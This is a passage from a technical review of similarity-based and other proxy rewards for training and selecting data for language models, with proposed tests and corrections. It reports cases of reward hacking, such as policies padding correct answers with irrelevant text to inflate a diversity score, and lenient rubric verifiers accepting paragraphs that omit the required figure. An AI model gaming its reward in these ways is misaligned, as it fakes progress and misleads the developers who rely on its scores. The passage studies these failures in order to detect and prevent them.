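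The comparison with fine-tuning deserves less weight. Lins and Xu claim an advantage of up to 50 times, which comes from the fine-tuned model's score of 1.2% in the fourth row. The same model scored 53.3% when it had search results, which suggests that it had stopped answering in the expected form without them. On generation tasks, Lins and Xu also report the best of five trials rather than the average, which makes the scores somewhat too high.

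Ranking outputs by cross-entropy instead of cosine similarity when building the reward model produced a policy that did no better on MS MARCO than the original Llama 3, which supports the use of embeddings. Similarity also did much better than a reward model based on a language model's judgements. But with search results, the judgement-based method scored a ROUGE-L of 16.6, well below the untrained model, so it was probably a poor example of its kind.

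As in the Tibetan experiments, fine-tuning produced outputs slightly closer to the references than reinforcement learning did, so neither study tested the upper range of the reward.

### Padding to change an embedding

Clear failures come from studies in which a policy could raise one part of its reward without affecting another. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, wanted a model to give varied answers to the same prompt. They embedded several answers with all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and rewarded the group for being spread out:

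group reward = sum of quality scores + α log det(L + I)

L is the table of cosines between the answers' embeddings, I is the identity matrix, and det is the determinant. The determinant is larger when the embeddings point in many different directions. Four identical answers give a determinant of 5 and a diversity term of 1.61, compared with 16 and 2.77 for four answers with cosines of 0 between them.

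In reasoning tasks, the obvious quality score is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. With that score, the model learned to give the correct answer first and then add random or irrelevant text. The extra text did not affect the correctness check, but the encoder embedded the whole response, so padding four identical solutions could raise diversity by as much as 1.16 without reducing correctness. This reward favors dissimilarity rather than similarity to an expert set, but it relies on the same assumption, that the embedding changes only when the relevant meaning changes.

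A developer might try to prevent this by also rewarding similarity between each response and its prompt. That would rule out random padding, but the model could still pad each response with different text on the prompt's topic, which would keep the response similar to the prompt.

Chen and colleagues instead replaced the correctness check with a reward model that scores the whole response. At their usual settings, adding the diversity term raised the score for the best of ten attempts on GSM8K from 87.9 to 91.2, while the first-attempt score fell slightly, from 76.8 to 76.3.

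The repair had limits, which appeared when they multiplied I by a factor γ below 1. For two answers, the gap in log det(L + γI) between an identical pair and an unrelated pair is 0.29 when γ is 1 and 1.75 when γ is 0.1, so a small γ makes the diversity reward much steeper. These are the results on Dolly, a set of general instructions, with α at 1. Variety is the share of distinct words in ten responses, and quality is the reward model's score for a single response.

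| γ | Variety | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 6.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 6.72 |
| 0.1 | 0.57 | 3.44 |

This is close to the pattern that defines reward hacking. As the pressure on the embedding term grew, variety kept rising, while quality held steady and then fell sharply. (Elsewhere the paper gives the quality at γ = 1 as 5.92, but the fall is large either way.) On GSM8K with α at 2, the first-attempt score likewise rose from 76.7 to 78.0 and then fell to 63.5. The fall on Dolly is especially notable because the reward model that measured quality there was also part of the reward, so the policy gave up some of that reward to gain more from the embedding term.

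The formula for the diversity reward also mattered. In a small experiment, the model gave 100 recommendations for a city to visit. Without a diversity reward, it chose Tokyo 97 times. Rewarding the average distance between pairs of answers led it to choose New Orleans 48 times and Asheville 37 times. Two tight clusters can have the same average distance as an even spread. With cosine distance (1 minus the cosine), for example, the average is 1.33 both for two pairs of identical answers that point in opposite directions and for four answers spread evenly in space. The determinant is different in these two cases, and rewarding it led the model to name 11 cities, although 45 of the 100 answers were Budapest.

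### Good filters that make poor rewards

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, used another kind of similarity, which doesn't involve embeddings at all. They trained models that compare two responses, write a critique and then say which response is better. A model can guess the better one half the time, and even strong models often chose correctly for bad reasons. Among the correct choices of Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, 26% came with a flawed critique. The researchers therefore added a reward for agreeing with a critique that a person had written. A separate language model lists the points in both critiques and matches them, which gives three possible scores:

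- recall: the share of the person's points that the model also made
- precision: the share of the model's points that the person also made
- F1: a combined score that is high only if both of the others are high

They first tested how well each score identified sound critiques in a set of 49. Recall over all points, with Gemini 2.5 Pro doing the matching, was the most accurate method they tried, getting 46 right. Asking Gemini directly whether each critique was correct got 36 right. They still chose F1 for training because recall tends to cause reward hacking.

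This follows from the definition of recall, because adding a point to a critique can raise recall but never lower it. If a person made two points, a critique that makes two points, one of which matches, has a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.5. A critique that lists 20 objections, including both of the person's points, has a recall of 1 but an F1 of only 0.18. Recall worked well on the 49 critiques because their writers had no reason to list everything they could think of, but a model rewarded for recall does.

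The final reward limits the pressure in two further ways. It adds a fixed bonus once F1 exceeds 0.5, so further agreement does not increase the reward, and it adds the bonus only if the model also chose the better response. Two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, did better on held-out comparisons with this reward than with one for the choice alone.

*RePro* (2025) used the same quality scores to select web documents and to reward a model for rewriting them, and found that a score useful for filtering may be a poor reward.

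Suppose a pool contains 10,000 worked solutions, of which 1,000 have numbered steps like the experts' examples. Careful writers tend to number their steps, so 80% of those 1,000 are correct, compared with 40% of the rest. A similarity score that is higher for numbered solutions is then a good filter, because keeping only those solutions raises the share of correct ones from 44% to 80%. But if a policy rewrites all 10,000 solutions with the same score as its reward, it can number the steps in every one without correcting any errors. The scores rise while the share of correct solutions stays at 44%.

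This is the causal form of Goodhart's law, and it is the main difference between a policy that edits text and one that only selects it. Selection benefits from any correlation between layout and correctness already in the pool, while editing breaks that correlation by changing the layout without making the text more correct.

Embedding scores share this weakness with rubric-based training, in which a language model verifier checks each response against a list of criteria. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that gains under the verifier used for training did not carry over to stronger verifiers, and that imprecise topical matching was one of the causes. For example, a criterion might require a response to state the maximum daily dose of a drug. A lenient verifier could accept a paragraph about dosage that never gives the figure, and a policy that learned to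 write such paragraphs would keep its reward until a stricter verifier checked them. A sentence encoder that mostly captures topic could make the same mistake.

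## Methods for detecting and correcting a misleading reward

Stricter verifiers exposed the false gains in rubric-based training. A similarity reward also needs a check that does not rely on the encoder, and the developer in the opening case, with 100,000 candidate pairs and 50 expert examples, can run several. The protocol below is a proposal, though parts of it have precedents. For example, Nayak and colleagues trained models on separate distance bands, and Gao trained models at six filter strengths. The combination, sample sizes and cutoffs are new and based on simple arithmetic rather than a trial of the whole procedure.

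### A test protocol for the opening case

A developer can test whether the reward recognizes good data by holding out each expert in turn. Suppose five experts wrote ten examples each. The developer uses the 40 examples from four of them as references and scores the fifth expert's ten as if they were ordinary candidates. Repeating this for each expert gives all 50 examples a score based only on other experts' work. If only 15 of the 50 would make the top 5% of the pool, the reward is rejecting most of the kind of work it should find. This test shows when the reward misjudges good data that differ from the references. It doesn't detect bad examples that resemble the references, because these can rank above good examples that also score well. It also can't detect a habit that all five experts share.

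**People can rate pairs without seeing the scores.** The developer draws 100 pairs from each of five score bands: the top 1%, the next 4%, the next 15%, the next 30%, and the bottom half. Raters see all 500 in random order and judge correctness separately from style. At a minute per pair, this takes about eight hours.

The highest-scoring examples need their own sampling band. The 100 fluent wrong answers in the first section's example make up only 2% of the top 5,000, so a random sample of 100 from that group has a 13% chance of containing none of them. They make up 10% of the top 1,000, so a random sample of 100 of those would contain about ten.

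If 70 of the 100 pairs in a band are correct, the standard error is

√(0.70 × 0.30/100) ≈ 0.046

or 4.6 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 61% to 79%. A fall from 70% in one band to 60% in the next could easily be chance, while a fall to 50% almost certainly isn't. Halving the error takes four times as many ratings.

Ratings can reveal lookalikes and show whether quality falls as the score rises. Raters miss mistakes they lack the time or knowledge to notice, and they miss repetition because they judge each pair alone. A pair can also read well but be poor training data for a particular model.

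**Comparison with random and matched selections.** Comparing a model trained on the selected pairs with one trained on random pairs shows whether selection helped, but any gain may come only from the selected pairs' topic or length. To check this, the developer trains another model on matched pairs, drawing for each selected pair another of similar length and topic, regardless of its score. Suppose the model scores 60% with random data, 64% with matched data and 65% with data selected by the similarity reward. Topic and length then account for four of the five points gained, and a much simpler selection rule could have produced those four. Topic labels should come from the data's sources or from word counts, because clusters made with the reward's encoder would bring its errors into the comparison. This method doesn't isolate the effect of unmatched features, such as style.

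**Rescoring with a second encoder** shows how far the selection depends on one encoder's errors, including sticky tokens. The developer should compare ranks, since cosines from different encoders have no common scale. Two unrelated rankings would share about 250 of their top 5,000 pairs by chance. If the two encoders' top 5,000 lists share 3,000 pairs, raters can read a sample of the 2,000 that only the original encoder selected. Rescoring misses errors that both encoders make, such as rewarding relevance regardless of correctness.

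**The developer can train models at several levels of selection pressure** by drawing 1,000 pairs at random from each of the top 1%, 5%, 20% and 50% by similarity, and from the whole pool. The whole-pool sample also serves as the random comparison. Every model trains on the same amount of data, unlike in the LAMDAS experiment. Three runs for each of these five sets and for the matched set make 18 short training runs. If task scores peak at the top 20% and fall at stricter cuts while similarity keeps rising, the reward shows the pattern that defines hacking.

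A small peak may be due to chance. If repeated runs have a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between two three-run averages has a standard error of √(2/3) ≈ 0.8 points, so a peak should stand out by at least two standard errors, or 1.6 points. The tests should also include tasks unlike the experts' examples, or they will miss declines like the one in reading comprehension after selection with Arena Hard. Even then, this step doesn't identify the cause of a decline, and the best fraction for 1,000 pairs may not be the best for 5,000. Nayak and colleagues found that the advantage of careful selection over random selection generally shrank as the number of training examples grew.

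If quality peaks before the planned cutoff, the quickest correction is to loosen it, as HedgeTune does for best-of-n sampling. Other corrections change the reward itself.

### Updating the reward during training

In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) studied how to train a model when experts can judge only a small share of its outputs. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan experiments in AI alignment research. A stronger language model, Claude Opus 4.1 or 4.5, stood in for the human expert. It wrote a critique of each text it judged and scored it out of 100.

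Ye and Benton used a grader built from the same model as the writer for routine scoring. Training against this grader alone soon lowered the expert's scores, so they collected fresh expert critiques throughout training and used them to correct the grader. In one version, they rewrote the grader's instructions whenever the expert's scores began to fall. In another, they fine-tuned the grader on the critiques at fixed intervals.

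They measured success by the share of the performance gap recovered:

(score with the method − starting score) / (score with direct expert training − starting score)

Direct training on the expert's scores raised those scores by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans. Recovering 35% of the gap on stories therefore means a gain of about 14 points. The table compares the number of expert judgements with the number used in direct training.

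| Grader | Stories: gap recovered | Stories: judgements | Plans: gap recovered | Plans: judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions, stopped at the peak | 8% | – | 39% | – |
| Instructions rewritten as a rubric | up to 35% | 1/50 | about 35% | 1/30 |
| Fine-tuned, fewer critiques | about 80% | 1/20 | 100% | 1/10 |
| Fine-tuned, more critiques | 100% | 1/3 | 100% | – |

Even the smallest of these budgets is far above 50. The rubric run on stories took about 3,000 judgements, which implies about 150,000 for direct training and 7,500 for the 80% result. Writing each rubric took only ten graded examples, and most of the judgements went into choosing between rubrics and checking whether the expert's scores had started to fall. Fifty examples may therefore be enough to define a reward but too few to show that it still works under optimisation.

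Graders trained on the expert's critiques alone did as well as those that also learned from the scores, but a grader trained only on the scores failed within 200 training steps after each update. When Ye and Benton restarted training from the original model with graders from different stages, only the graders that had learned from later outputs as well as the original model's recovered the whole gap. A developer who wants to correct a data selector should probably ask experts to judge what the selector picks, not just a random sample of the pool.

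A positive correlation between grader and expert was not a sufficient safeguard, because in some later rounds it persisted while training lowered the expert's scores. Similarly, the score in the lookalike pool correlated with quality overall but failed among the highest-scoring examples.

The study covers two tasks, with one or two runs per method. The same expert supplied the corrections and measured the result, so adopting one of the expert's errors would count as an improvement. Human experts may disagree with one another more than a single model disagrees with itself, which could raise the number of judgements needed.

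### Agreement between gradients

Another correction, based on the same idea as LESS and OPUS, replaces similarity between texts with agreement between their effects on the model. An example's gradient gives, up to a sign, the direction in which a small change to the weights most improves the model's performance on that example. If a candidate's direction is g and the average direction for a set of trusted examples is G, a small training step on the candidate improves performance on the trusted set by about g · G times the step size.

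For a model with two weights, let G be (3, 4). Candidate A has g = (4, 3), which gives a dot product of 24 and a cosine of 0.96. Candidate B has g = (30, −10), which gives a dot product of 50 but a cosine of 0.32. B has the larger dot product because its gradient is large, even though its direction is further from G's. Large steps also make the approximation less reliable.

*GradAlign* (Yang, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses the cosine between gradients to choose problems for reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to each trusted problem, and a judge marks them right or wrong. GradAlign uses these marks to calculate a gradient, the direction in which to change the model's weights to make right answers more likely, and averages the gradients over the trusted problems. It then calculates a gradient for each candidate problem in the same way and trains on the candidates whose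 gradients have the highest cosine with the average. It repeats the calculation every ten steps because the gradients change as the model learns.

In one experiment, Yang and colleagues gave half the candidate problems random marks. Only 18% of GradAlign's initial selection came from this corrupted half, although the share rose to 30% after 100 steps. The trained model averaged 44.4 on two sets of competition problems, against 37.2 with random selection. A common rule of thumb, preferring problems that the model solves about half the time, led to a score of only 15.2. The random marks made corrupted problems look half solved, so they made up more than 80% of that selection.

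The next results, from uncorrupted data, show what happens when the trusted set matches the test closely and when it matches only partly. AMC and AIME are American mathematics competitions, and AIME is harder.

| Trusted set | Test | Random | GradAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown number puzzles | Countdown | 10.4 | 34.0 |
| AMC 2022 | AMC 2023 | 60.0 | 64.2 |
| AMC 2022 | AIME 2024 and 2025 | 17.2 | 18.3 |
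| SuperGPQA and TheoremQA | TheoremQA | 55.2 | 59.3 |
| SuperGPQA and TheoremQA | SuperGPQA | 35.5 | 35.7 |

The gain from AMC 2022 was 4.2 points on the next year's AMC but only 1.1 on AIME, which is less than one of the 60 problems in the two years of AIME. Gains can also fail to carry over within one benchmark. GradAlign beat random selection by 3.9 points on the SuperGPQA questions in the trusted set, but by only 0.2 on the held-out questions. Yang and colleagues warn that a trusted set unlike the target would steer selection towards the wrong problems, though they did not test a complete mismatch.

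A bound proved by Nayak and colleagues explains why better selection can't solve this. Leaving out some further terms, it has the form

target loss ≤ distance(selected, trusted) + distance(trusted, target) + training error

Selection can bring the selected data closer to the trusted data, but it can't change how far the trusted data is from the target. The bound also includes the training error because data can lie close to the trusted examples and still be noisy or contradictory. The proof assumes a kind of loss that language models don't use, so the bound helps identify what can go wrong but isn't guaranteed to hold for them.

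The number of trusted examples seems to matter less than their match to the target. On Countdown, GradAlign scored 32.7 with 10 trusted problems, 32.1 with 30 and 34.0 with 100. Countdown puzzles are all alike, so a more varied task would probably need more trusted examples.

Yang and colleagues estimate that the method requires extra compute equal to about 65% of that used for training when it keeps a quarter of the candidates. Stricter selection takes more compute because the method has to process more candidates for each one it keeps. By the same accounting, keeping 5%, as in the Countdown experiment and the opening case, takes about 3.3 times as much compute as the training itself. The similarity scores are also noisy. When the researchers calculated them twice with 32 answers per problem, the two sets had a correlation of only 0.30, and the standard setting uses 16 answers.

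### Filtering against real data

GradAlign needs problems with checkable answers. *Let Training Guide Selection* (Wu, Lakdawala and colleagues, 2026) applies gradient agreement to ordinary supervised training. Its method, FROST, filters computer-generated examples while a model trains on a mixture of real and generated data. FROST keeps a running average, G, of the gradients from the real data and scores each generated example by the dot product g · G, where g is the example's gradient. To save compute, it uses the gradients for only one layer's weights.

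FROST then compares each batch's average score with the averages of recent batches. If the batch's average is between 0.025 standard deviations below and 1 above the recent mean, FROST keeps the whole batch. Otherwise it filters the examples one by one. In the public experiments, it dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of the batch and any examples with extremely high scores.

One reason to distrust high gradient-agreement scores is an experiment by Wu and colleagues. They continued training the same partly trained image classifier on batches from different score ranges, three times for each range. The highest-scoring batches gave a higher early peak in accuracy, but after 30 steps their average accuracy was 57.2%, compared with 59.9% for moderate-scoring batches. Gradient agreement is therefore also a proxy, and selecting for the highest values can do worse than selecting for moderate ones.

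The image experiments directly compare FROST with DS3, an embedding-similarity method that groups generated images by their embeddings and samples from the groups closest to real images. Each method dropped about a quarter of the generated images, and Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison with three image generators. Relative to keeping every image, accuracy rose by an average of 0.8 points with FROST, 0.06 with random dropping and 0.04 with DS3. Selecting images by their closeness to real ones in embedding space therefore did no better than random dropping here, although dropping a quarter of a pool is very mild selection pressure.

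FROST also helped a language model translate questions into database queries. With FROST's selection, the model answered 65.7% of the 1,034 test questions correctly, compared with 64.8% with all the generated data and 64.1% with random dropping. The gain over using all the data is about nine questions. In an advertising system at Meta, adding all the generated examples worsened a measure of prediction error by 0.211%, while adding only FROST's selection improved it by 0.096%. Wu and colleagues note that earlier work on such systems treats a change of 0.02% as significant.

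FROST slowed training by only 6% to 7% in the two systems where the researchers measured the slowdown, but its trusted set is an entire real training set, with 8,659 human-written pairs in the database experiment and billions of examples in the advertising one. The model would soon memorise a trusted set of 50 examples, and their gradients would then give little guidance. The real training data also came from the same source as the test data in each experiment, so the results don't show how FROST behaves when the two differ.

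### Validation loss as a proxy

Many gradient methods, and rewards based on measured improvement, are designed to lower a model's loss on trusted examples. This loss is an average over every token, but success at a task may depend on just one, such as the last token of a 100-token worked solution when that token is the answer.

| | Probability of each of the first 99 tokens | Probability of the right answer | Average loss |
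|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.69 |
| Model B | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.53 |

Model B has the lower loss because it predicts the experts' wording better, but it is far less likely to produce the right answer when given the same working. A selector rewarded for lower loss would choose the data that produced model B.

Nayak and colleagues trained on the candidates closest to each target. Selections made with LESS, the gradient method, gave much lower loss on the target examples than selections made with a sentence encoder, but the encoder's selections led to better task scores on four of the five tasks. *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that the data mixture with the lowest validation loss did not consistently give the best results on other tests, and attributed this to differences between the validation data and the tests.

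Other results are more favourable to validation loss. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found that it ranked runs reasonably well when the model, dataset and training method stayed the same. Its rank correlation with judged quality was between −0.38 and −0.88, where −1 would mean that lower loss always went with higher quality. The relationship did not carry over between model families. *An Empirical Study on Influence-Based Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) calls validation loss a highly reliable proxy. Its evidence comes from successive checkpoints of a small programming model, taken from one training run in which loss and task performance improved together. Neither result comes from comparing models trained on different data, which is the comparison a data selector needs.

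One remedy is to use pairs of responses, one better and one worse, and to select data that make the model favour the better one. If two solutions differ only in the final answer, the probabilities of the other 99 tokens cancel out:

log p(better) − log p(worse) = log [p(right answer) / p(wrong answer)]

If model A gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.2 and model B gives it 0.7, the difference is 1.1 for A and −1.9 for B, so A, the model that answers correctly, ranks higher. Preferences are still a proxy, since experts may favour a response for its style. Someone also has to supply a worse response for every target prompt.

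### Labour, compute and access

| Correction | Expert labour | Extra compute | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test protocol | 500 short ratings | 18 short training runs and a second encoding of the pool | Ability to fine-tune |
| Updated grader (Ye and Benton) | Thousands of written critiques | A grader model scores every output | Outputs, plus the ability to fine-tune the grader for the best results |
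| GradAlign | 10 to 200 problems with known answers | About 65% when keeping a quarter of the pool, 330% when keeping 5% | Gradients throughout training |
| FROST | None beyond a real training set | Training 6% to 7% slower | Gradients of one layer throughout training |
| Preference pairs | A better and a worse response for each target prompt | Gradients for the whole pool | Gradients |

At ten minutes per critique, the 7,500 judgements behind the 80% result on stories would take a person 1,250 hours, compared with about eight hours for the protocol's ratings. That much work is easier to justify for a reward that a developer will reuse than for a single selection of 5,000 pairs.

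Gradient methods need less expert input but require access to the model's gradients, which a developer who fine-tunes through a company's interface usually can't obtain. The developer may be able to use gradients from a smaller open model instead. Nayak and colleagues found that models with as few as 135 million parameters could select examples for training much larger ones, using a fraction of the compute. They also found that the advantage of gradients depends on the pool. With a different collection of instructions, the sentence encoder and RDS+ matched or beat the gradient method on task scores, so it is worth running the embedding reward through the protocol before replacing it.
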